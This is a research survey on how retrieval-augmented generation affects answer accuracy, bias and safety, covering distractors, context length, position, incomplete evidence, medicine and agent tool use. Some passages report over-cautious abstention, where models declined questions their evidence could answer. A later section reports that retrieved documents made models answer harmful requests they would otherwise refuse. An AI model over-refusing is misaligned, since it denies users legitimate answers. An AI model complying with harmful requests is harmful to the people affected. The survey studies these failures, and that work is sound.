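They tested how such losses affect answers using HotpotQA and a 7-billion-parameter model. Across three replacement retrievers, only 15% to 21% of the losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one, mainly because the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. When it had been right, it became wrong in 76 of 79 cases. An average retrieval score can't identify the few questions where the model had been using the evidence successfully, so a developer who changes retrievers should rerun the questions that the old system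 answered correctly.

How well a retrieval score predicts accuracy also depends on the model. On the same five datasets, nDCG's average correlation was 0.64 for Llama 70B and 0.43 for Qwen 7B. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that the passages that help one model often don't help another. Scores that use the model's own behaviour, such as eRAG and UDCG, can account for these differences, but the developer has to recalculate them for each new model. UDCG also requires access to the model's output probabilities.

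Counting distractors is most useful when the retrieved sets contain similar numbers of relevant passages, because precision and nDCG then give those sets similar scores. It also matters more when a wrong answer is worse than an abstention. A shop that sends uncertain refund requests to a person would benefit from the lower rate of wrong answers in the UDCG experiments, even though the share of correct answers barely changed.

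A score that predicts accuracy may not predict groundedness. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, compared many versions of a RAG system and found a correlation of −0.01 between nDCG and the groundedness of the answers. A developer who chooses a system by nDCG alone could therefore easily end up with one whose answers go beyond their sources. The result doesn't show that retrieval is irrelevant to groundedness, because they measured the two scores on different queries and the versions differed in more than retrieval. Some also had the model check its evidence, which affected groundedness much more than nDCG.

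## When good retrieval makes answers less accurate

A retriever can find the right document and still leave the model with a worse answer than it would have given without retrieval. The other documents may mislead the model, the extra text may weaken its reasoning, the useful passage may be in a bad position, or related but incomplete evidence may lead the model to answer when it should abstain. Adding documents often causes several of these problems at once, so researchers need a separate control for each.

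### Distractors

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure that UDCG builds on. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model answers instead of abstaining when it sees only that irrelevant passage. Measuring it takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. However, the score can also be high because the model ignores the instruction to abstain and answers from memory. This would raise the scores of all passages for the same question, so Amiraz and colleagues treat the score mainly as a way to rank those passages against each other.

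They then tested whether the score predicts harm when the right passage is also present. They gave models the passage that answers a question from Natural Questions, either alone or with one distractor. Weak distractors had an effect below 0.2 and hard ones had an effect above 0.8. These are the accuracies for four of the seven models, averaged over both orders of the two passages:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
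|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |

The hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across all seven models. As in the UDCG experiments, standard retrieval scores don't distinguish between the two kinds of distractor.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distracting passage describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave the mistaken answer. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for that model but only 0.04 for Llama 70B. Different models rank passages similarly, so Amiraz and colleagues argue that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. The size of the effect can still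 differ greatly between models, so a developer should measure it on the model that the product uses.

Newer reasoning models are also vulnerable. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a hard distractor to problems from 11 datasets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% with the random document and to 37.4% with the distractor. On another question-answering dataset, SealQA, the distractor lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points. An LLM wrote the distractors specifically for each question, so they may be more harmful than the passages a retriever would normally find.

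Distractors also make the prompt longer, which could account for some of the harm. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with contexts of 20 short excerpts, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2, a small model, gave the exact answer to 52.5% of questions with only the right excerpt in its prompt, and to 24.5% with 19 highly ranked distractors added. Replacing 15 of the distractors with lower-ranked excerpts of the same length raised the score from 24.5% to 30.5%.

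The content of those distractors therefore explains 6 of the 28 points lost. Length, the number of excerpts and the four remaining distractors could contribute to the rest. In a second small model, the gain of 4.5 points could have been due to chance, and it disappeared with longer excerpts. Distraction has an effect separate from length, but this experiment doesn't show that it is the larger effect.

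Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that distractors reduced accuracy but that adding random documents could raise it by up to about 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain in *The Powerless Noise* under the original conditions, which included two early 7-billion-parameter models and a 15-token answer limit. The gain shrank or vanished with newer models, looser instructions and a 100-token limit. Many of the errors were truncated or malformed answers, so the random documents may have affected the form of the answers more than how the model used evidence.

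### Stronger retrievers and harder distractors

A better retriever finds more relevant passages, but the wrong passages it returns also look more relevant. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with a stronger retriever, e5. On Natural Questions, recall at 40 was 0.73 for BM25 and 0.90 for e5. As the researchers added more of e5's results to the context, the accuracy of four models rose, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

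To isolate the effect of wrong passages, Jin and colleagues gave three models one right passage and a growing number of wrong ones from different retrievers. Wrong passages from e5 lowered accuracy more than those from BM25 or a random sample. A developer comparing the retrievers by precision would not have expected this, because e5 had the higher precision.

*Rerankers*, models that re-order the first search results by relevance, can make the problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that after reranking, the irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting on average. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues used retrievers that match meaning instead of words and found at least one hard distractor in the top ten results for over 60% of questions.

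A strong retriever is still a better choice than a weak one. In the same study, Qwen 7B answered 68.0% of questions correctly with the top five passages from a strong retriever and 51.2% with those from BM25. The extra relevant passages raised accuracy far more than the harder distractors lowered it. But adding more passages after a strong retriever has already found the answer can lower accuracy, so a developer should choose the number of passages by testing the answers.

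Training can make models more resistant to distractors. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 8B on 800 questions with either ordinary reranked results or deliberately hard distractors, then tested it on other questions from Natural Questions:

| Training | Accuracy with a relevant passage | Accuracy without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Reranked results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
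| Hard distractors | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Compared with ordinary results, the hard distractors helped only when the context had no relevant passage. The model apparently learned to ignore bad passages and answer from memory. That helps with trivia, but a refund agent that can't find the shop's policy shouldn't make one up.

Telling a model to ignore distractors helps little. In Lee and colleagues' tests with hard distractors, a small Qwen model averaged 24.6 with no remedy and 25.0 with a modified prompt. Fine-tuning on examples lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

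### Context length

Length can reduce accuracy even when nothing in the context is misleading. Du and colleagues blocked models from attending to the filler, so it could not distract them, and the only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points with 30,000 tokens of blocked filler, depending on the task and the model.

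Accuracy also fell when the researchers put blank space before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question, so distance doesn't fully explain the loss. Llama lost up to 20 points there and Mistral 17. The results for Claude, including the loss of 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions, are less trustworthy because the paper prints identical figures for Claude on two different tasks and gives different versions of the model in its text and table.

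Recall doesn't measure this harm, because adding documents never lowers recall. Precision falls as irrelevant documents accumulate, but it counts a one-line note and a ten-page manual equally. The number of tokens is a better warning sign, although its effect on accuracy depends on the model.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved without filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-context test. The method fails if the model copies out the wrong evidence, so it can't replace protection against distractors.

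Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of puzzles fell from 44.2% to 42.0% when its prompt was padded from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. The drop was not statistically significant. But the shorter prompt was already long, and in Du and colleagues' experiments much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens.

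*ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, found that most scores declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some dropped abruptly, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000. On another benchmark, *CL-bench* (2026), most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. The tasks with long contexts may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole difference.

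Irrelevant text in the prompt may make answers less accurate by causing models to reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter reasoning for the same problems when the prompt included such text. The experimenters read the reasoning of one of these models and found a brief dismissal of the extra text as irrelevant, but no sign of confusion. A developer who checks the reasoning for signs of distraction could miss the effect.

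### Position

In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues described the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information at the start or end of a prompt better than information in the middle. For GPT-3.5, moving the document containing the answer to the middle could lower its accuracy by more than 20 points.

The effect is much smaller in recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and moved the right one through five positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Some of this could be chance, since the best and worst of five results will usually differ a little. But DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. The other documents were random, so the test doesn't show what happens when several passages seem relevant.

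Cuconasu and colleagues placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors and found that Qwen 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the relevant passage came second to 82.7% when it came last. A hard distractor was more likely to mislead the model when it came at the start or end than in the middle.

Cuconasu and colleagues then used the top five passages from a real search. Accuracy was 68.5% in the retriever's order, 71.0% in random order and 71.7% when they put the highest-ranked passages in the model's preferred positions. Across four models, no ordering was significantly better than shuffling. They explain that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so a strategy that moves relevant passages into good positions also moves distractors there.

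In contrast, Jin and colleagues found that placing the highest-ranked passages at the start and end clearly helped, but only when there were many passages. Cuconasu and colleagues used five or ten, so the two results are compatible.

A higher nDCG score wouldn't show how a passage's position affects accuracy. With a single relevant passage, nDCG is 1 when the passage comes first and 0.39 when it comes fifth, but Qwen 7B was slightly more accurate when it came fifth (82.7% against 80.8%). For short lists and current models, a developer will probably gain more from removing distractors than from reordering passages.

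### Incomplete evidence

A passage can be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question. The 60-day policy is relevant to every refund request for broken headphones, but without the delivery date the agent can't apply it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as *sufficient* if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

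This judgement doesn't require a known correct answer, so a system can make it while in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from three datasets, then examined when models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained.

Retrieval made the models less likely to abstain. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of the extra answers were right, and overall accuracy improved. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

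A sufficiency score would flag many of these cases, but making the model abstain on all of them would also remove correct answers. The best models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, mostly because they already knew the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

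Evidence can be sufficient by this definition and still be false. A passage that gives the wrong refund period is sufficient because it supports a plausible answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested such cases by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and adding four passages that didn't contain the answer. An explicit instruction to abstain worked well for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that the context only partly covers.

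Training a model to abstain can also make it too cautious. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 24.5% of questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for the original model. It was no more accurate on the questions it attempted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the training taught the model to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepted answers from memory. Models without this training can be overcautious too. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of abstaining despite having enough evidence, at 0.259.

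### A field test in medicine

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined all the stages together in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They collected 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

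Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages supported 33% of the points that the experts considered essential to a correct answer. GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages and Llama only 28%, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. A citation doesn't prove that a passage influenced the answer, so these figures show only which passages the models appeared to use.

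Retrieval lowered all the measures of answer quality:

| Measure | Change for GPT-4o (points) | Change for Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual errors | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The exact size of the harm is uncertain because the largest change, from 68% to 62% of GPT-4o's answers, amounts to only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct. Accuracy also fell on the full set of exam questions, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

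Better scoring of retrieval would have revealed part of this problem, since 22% precision is a clear warning. But it would not have shown that retrieval can lead a model to leave out things it already knows. Of the essential points that no passage supported, Llama covered 51.3% without retrieval and 44.8% with it. It seems to have limited its answers to the topics in the passages. Detecting this requires comparing them with answers written without retrieval.

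Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query. With 16 passages on the MedQA exam questions, Llama's accuracy changed as follows:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2% |
| Standard retrieval | 66.0% |
| With the filter | 72.0% |
| With the new query | 73.4% |
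| With both | 76.2% |

Here the remedies turned a small loss into a gain of 9 points over no retrieval. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on two harder datasets but did not improve on the three where it already did well. These gains are the best results across several passage counts, so they may be slightly inflated.

Other medical studies differ on retrieval's net effect. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found only small and inconsistent gains in five open-weight models. An earlier study of eye-care questions, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, found that retrieval raised the share of correct references from 20.6% to 54.5% but lowered experts' rating of answer accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23. A developer who scored only the references would have concluded that the answers had improved.

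In contrast, *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports an average gain of 5.8 points from a system that can search in several rounds. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), retrieval also helped considerably with questions about rare clinical cases that standard guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 with five retrieved case reports did better than specialised medical models that received the correct report. Models did poorly on these questions without retrieval, so the reports could help much more than they would on routine exam questions.

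## When retrieval makes answers more biased or less safe

An answer can be correct, match its sources and still add to a bias. If a user asks for a famous playwright, "William Shakespeare" is a good answer. But a model that names men in nine out of ten such answers gives a skewed picture, which only becomes visible across many questions. Retrieval can create or increase this kind of bias. It can also make a model less safe, meaning that the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

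Retrieval can make answers more biased or less safe in three ways. The model may repeat the slant of documents in the collection. The retriever may favour some documents over equally relevant ones. And the model may behave differently when it has documents to read, even if they look harmless. Developers need to tell these apart, because removing slanted documents won't correct a skewed retriever or a change in the model's own behaviour. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and Wu, 2024), an early study, found unfairness at both the retrieval and generation stages, despite advances in accuracy.

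### Slanted documents

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested documents that are accurate but argue for only one side. They took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added such documents to the collection. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five search results. Another model then labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). These are the average scores:

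| Added documents as a share of the topic's debate documents | Added documents support | Added documents oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

Without added documents, the average was +0.04. Both columns use the same questions and the same number of added documents, so neither a longer prompt nor retrieval itself can easily explain the gap of 0.70 in the last row. Four other models also shifted in the direction of the added documents, though Gemma-4-31B moved only slightly when the documents opposed the proposal.

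The retriever made the problem worse by returning the added documents disproportionately often. In the last row, they were 18.9% of the debate documents but 35% of the top five results when they supported the proposal and 28% when they opposed it. A language model wrote them, so they may have matched the questions unusually well.

The usual scores may not have revealed the slant. Two people checked 252 of the added documents and found that all of them made verifiable claims that their sources supported. An answer that faithfully repeats such a document should get a high groundedness score. Yang and colleagues make this argument, but they rated answer quality only for the collection without added documents, so they haven't shown that groundedness stayed high as the slant increased.

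Biased documents may also affect answers to questions on other subjects. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions don't give enough information to settle the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The researchers built collections with biased examples about one group characteristic and fair examples about another, then compared the answers with those from entirely fair collections. Biased examples about other characteristics generally made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini less fair on questions about religion and disability, but fairer on questions about physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

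*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports a different result for physical appearance. Stereotyped documents about other subjects raised Qwen-7B's bias score on ambiguous questions about appearance from 10.8 to 23.5. But the 10.8 score comes from a run without retrieval, so the increase includes any effect of reading documents at all. The comparison with fair documents removes that effect, so it better tests whether stereotypes spread from one subject to another.

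Better ranking doesn't solve the problem when the documents themselves are biased. Hu and colleagues also gave GPT models toxic documents and tested several common improvements to retrieval. Reordering the documents by relevance hardly changed the toxicity of the answers, while summarising them first reduced it the most.

### Retrievers that favour some documents

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested the retriever's own contribution in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* by changing only the *embedder*, the model that converts queries and documents into lists of numbers so that the retriever can compare them. They trained it to varying degrees to prefer documents about women, or documents with conservative views, and connected 20 versions for each bias to six LLMs. Each question could be answered correctly either way, for example with a male or a female athlete.

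They scored bias from −1 (all answers name men, or all take the liberal side) to +1 (all name women, or all take the conservative side), and described the results with a linear model:

$$R_b = s\,E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

Here $R_b$ is the bias of the whole system, $E_b$ is the bias of the retriever's top-ranked documents, $L_b$ is the model's bias without retrieval, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as the quality of the documents. The sensitivity $s$ measures how strongly $R_b$ depends on $E_b$.

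Across all six LLMs, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the embedder's bias. With the original embedder, the gender score was −0.25 for the retrieved documents and −0.62 for Llama 8B's answers. The answers became balanced only when the documents' score reached about +0.38, so a balanced retriever would still have left this system biased towards men.

The standard retrieval score barely reflected these changes. On a general benchmark, the original embedder had an nDCG of 0.526 for the top result. The versions that balanced the systems' answers on gender scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those that balanced them on politics scored between 0.481 and 0.526. A developer who compared these embedders by nDCG could easily choose one that makes the answers much more biased. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a single comparison before and after retrieval, because the researchers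 varied the retriever's bias in many steps while keeping the model and the collection the same.

A retriever can also respond to signs of who is asking. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, had a model write 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. The two questions in each pair covered the same aspect of the same story, but one sounded left-leaning and the other right-leaning. All six retrievers tended to favour articles from the side the question leaned towards, even in pairs where the retriever found a relevant article for both questions.

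The effect was small, however. Tang and colleagues subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones, and the result differed by only 0.023 to 0.045 between the two questions. That equals swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in every four to nine pairs of questions. They studied only retrieval, but even if answers followed the articles' slant exactly, the shift would be much smaller than the one the added documents caused.

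They also rewrote 4,999 patients' health questions with features of African American Language. All six retrievers then ranked the doctor's original reply lower, and the *mean reciprocal rank* (the average of 1 divided by the reply's rank) fell by 0.023 to 0.051. This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because the rewriting added some noise. Testing an equally heavy rewording without dialect features would show how large the overstatement is. The gap was usually larger for questions that patients had written in the dialect themselves, but those patients also asked about different topics. A retrieval score can reveal this kind of unfairness only if the developer calculates it separately for each group of users.

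### Harmless documents and riskier answers

Most evidence for the remaining route, a change in the model's own behaviour, comes from safety tests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. In eight of the models, retrieval considerably increased the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

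The researchers also classified the retrieved paragraphs and found no harmful answers in 94.7% of the sets. These are the shares of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | No retrieval | All paragraphs safe | At least one unsafe paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
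| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Safe documents therefore didn't prevent unsafe answers. Over 80% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with paragraphs that the classifiers considered safe. Some models were exceptions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time with safe paragraphs. Gemma's low figure is less reassuring, because Gemma also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test. The last column differs in its questions as well as its documents, so it doesn't show how much harm the unsafe paragraphs caused.

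When An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers, they found that the models sometimes misused harmless information and sometimes added their own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. A groundedness score might flag answers with such additions, but screening only the documents would miss them.

The experiment can't show exactly what caused the change, because the prompt with documents also contained a different instruction. A model told to answer from the documents may be less likely to refuse, whatever they contain. In a further test, a single document was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more documents generally led to more unsafe answers. This suggests that the documents contribute, but adding documents also makes the prompt longer. A test using irrelevant paragraphs of equal length, with the same instruction, would separate these explanations.

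A retrieved page's relevance may add to the harm. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that even web pages warning against a harmful request raised models' compliance by 25% on average compared with no retrieval. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured both answer quality and safety. Access to Wikipedia raised Llama 3.2's average score on factual questions from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, but lowered its refusal rate from 80% to 50% on one test of bias and from 98% to 86% on one test of harmful requests. Testing only factual questions would have missed the drop in refusals.

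Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more bias, since a model can answer a loaded question fairly. The comparison also replaced a plain model with an agent that chose its own searches, so the retrieved text may not explain the whole drop. Adding a safety instruction raised Llama's refusal rates back to 78% and 97% on these two tests, but GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on the same test of harmful requests fell from 85% to 76% with the instruction.

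In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that used only fair examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were still less fair with retrieval than without it on questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status. They chose "unknown" less often, and the researchers suggest that the documents made the models more confident.

The format of the documents is another possible explanation. Each fair example from BBQ was a question whose text settled the answer, followed by that answer. A model given several of these might treat every such question as having a definite answer, and so choose a person when it should choose "unknown". Repeating the comparison with ordinary articles on the same subjects would test this. The comparison shows that documents with fair content can still change a model's behaviour, but not that they usually do.

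### When retrieval reduces bias

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval could make a model less biased. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages from either Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages, and measured its preference for stereotypes on three combined benchmarks. A higher score means more bias:

| How the model answered | No retrieval | Wikipedia passages | Web passages |
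|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, retrieval reduced bias in nine of ten categories and increased only socioeconomic bias. Overall, retrieval lowered the bias score by about 0.4 for direct answers but raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 when the model reasoned first. Parihar and Cheng conclude that reasoning increases bias, but reasoning made almost no difference without retrieval, so the increase came from combining the two. Many current models reason before they answer, so the second row may be more relevant to them, although Llama-3-8B is an older model that reasoned only because it was prompted to.

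The researchers think the variety of the retrieved text counteracts stereotypes. Their comparison can't establish this, because unrelated passages of the same length might have lowered the score just as much. Each figure also comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes could be random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out a similar gap in audits of bias in medical advice. They rarely compare how often answers flip when the patient's group changes with how often they flip when nothing changes, although even a paraphrase can flip almost as many diagnoses as a gender swap.

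*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) also covers small models, but it reports that retrieval often made them less fair. Its examples include the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the documents and the test as much as on the model.

One reason may be that retrieval moves answers towards the slant of the retrieved documents, as it did in Kim and colleagues' results for political bias. Without retrieval, the three Llama models and Mistral scored between −0.81 and −0.89, which is strongly liberal. The documents were less slanted, at −0.43, and retrieval moved these models' scores to between −0.47 and −0.52. Gemma 9B started closer to neutral than the documents, at −0.14, and retrieval moved it to −0.25.

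Gender didn't follow this pattern. The documents were again less skewed than the models, with a score of −0.25, but the systems' scores with retrieval stayed between −0.51 and −0.66, about the same as without it. A developer who knows the bias of the retriever and the model separately still has to measure the bias of the two together.

### What balancing the sources costs

If slanted documents shift the answers, a developer can try to balance what the model reads. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to label each retrieved document as supporting, opposing or neutral. Their system then gives the model the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. They compared this with several alternatives, using the largest number of added documents:

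| Documents and instructions | Added documents support | Added documents oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five documents chosen for varied content | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Balanced documents | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced documents, with the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction alone did little because it can't supply the missing arguments. Choosing documents with varied content helped more, but five documents can make different points and still support the same side. When the added documents opposed the proposal, this method selected slightly fewer of them than balancing did (0.90 versus 0.99 per question), but its answers were more slanted. The mix of positions seems to matter more than the number of added documents.

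Balancing barely reduced answer quality. Another model rated the answers for the collection without added documents on five-point scales. With balancing and the instruction, the average score for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51, while accuracy and support from the sources each fell by less than 0.04. The classifier added about 1.5% to the answer time on a graphics processor. But equal numbers of documents suit only unsettled questions, because on a settled factual question they would give a false claim as much space as the truth.

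Developers can also correct bias by reordering the retrieved documents, as *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes for gender and political bias. This works with any retriever, without retraining it.

Much of the research on *fair ranking* has a different aim, which is to give equally useful documents an equal chance of being read. A retriever that always returns the same five documents never shows the model the sixth, even if it is just as good. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, replaced the fixed order with random draws in which the chance of picking document $d$ next is proportional to

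$$\exp\left(s_d^{\,\alpha}\right)$$

where $s_d$ is its retrieval score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, and $\alpha$ controls the randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, the best document is only about 2.7 times as likely to come first as the worst. With $\alpha = 8$, the order hardly varies.

The experiments covered 12 combinations of retriever and model on seven tasks. A document counted as useful if it improved the model's output when the model read it alone. When the rankings were slightly randomised, output was at least as good as with the fixed order for all 12 systems on a text-generation task that used news articles, and for 8 of the 12 on a classification task that used academic papers. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. In most systems, quality fell clearly only when the ranking was close to random.

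The models were small and are now old, so the drawback may differ for current ones. Equal exposure doesn't guarantee less social bias. If most of the useful documents about athletes describe men, a ranking that treats every document equally will still mostly return documents about men.

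## Tool outputs in multi-step agents

A tool result can determine the outcome by prompting the agent's next action, even if it contains no part of the answer. Suppose the refund agent opens an order record that has a tracking number but no delivery date. The record alone doesn't show whether the customer is within the 60 days, but the agent needs the tracking number to look up the delivery date.

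Tool-call accuracy would credit the agent for both lookups without showing that the delivery lookup depended on a number in the order record.

A tool can likewise score as relevant to a request without being useful at the current step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of finding an email and drafting a reply. Tools for searching, reading, drafting and sending all match the request, but only the search tool is useful until the agent knows which message it needs. Babu and Iyer listed what each of 100 tools requires and produces, then showed the agent only the next tool on the shortest path to the goal. On 102 synthetic tasks, this used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool. It also made the agent's choice trivial, so the experiment is better evidence of how many tokens long tool menus use than of how well agents choose.

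### Deleting a document and replaying the search

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured indirect effects in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and could search up to four times, reading up to ten passages after each search. They ran it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They then deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, from the search results at that step and replayed the run from that point.

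In one example, an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search found a passage that names Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party, so a model that reads only this passage can't answer the question. The agent used Lingle's name in its next query and found the party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a document *bridge evidence*.

Their utility score combines three differences between the original run and the replay:

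$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} = \text{F1}_{\text{original}} - \text{F1}_{\text{replay}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{query}} = \text{nDCG}_{\text{original}} - \text{nDCG}_{\text{replay}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{effort}} = \text{turns}_{\text{replay}} - \text{turns}_{\text{original}}$$

F1 measures how well the words of the final answer match the reference, from 0 to 1. nDCG is calculated for the agent's next search. A positive difference in F1, nDCG or effort means the document helped. The researchers rescale each difference to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range, then add the three together. The effort difference ranged from −2 to 3, so no change becomes 0.4 after rescaling. For the other two, no change becomes 0.5, so a document with no effect scores 1.4 in total.

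For comparison, the researchers measured each document's *static usefulness*, which is the F1 score of a model's answer from that document alone minus the F1 score of its answer without any documents. Across 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between static usefulness and the utility score was −0.026. In 35.7% of the observations, the document had a utility score above 1.4 but didn't improve the model's answer when used alone. The researchers count these cases as bridge evidence.

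### How much of the result is noise

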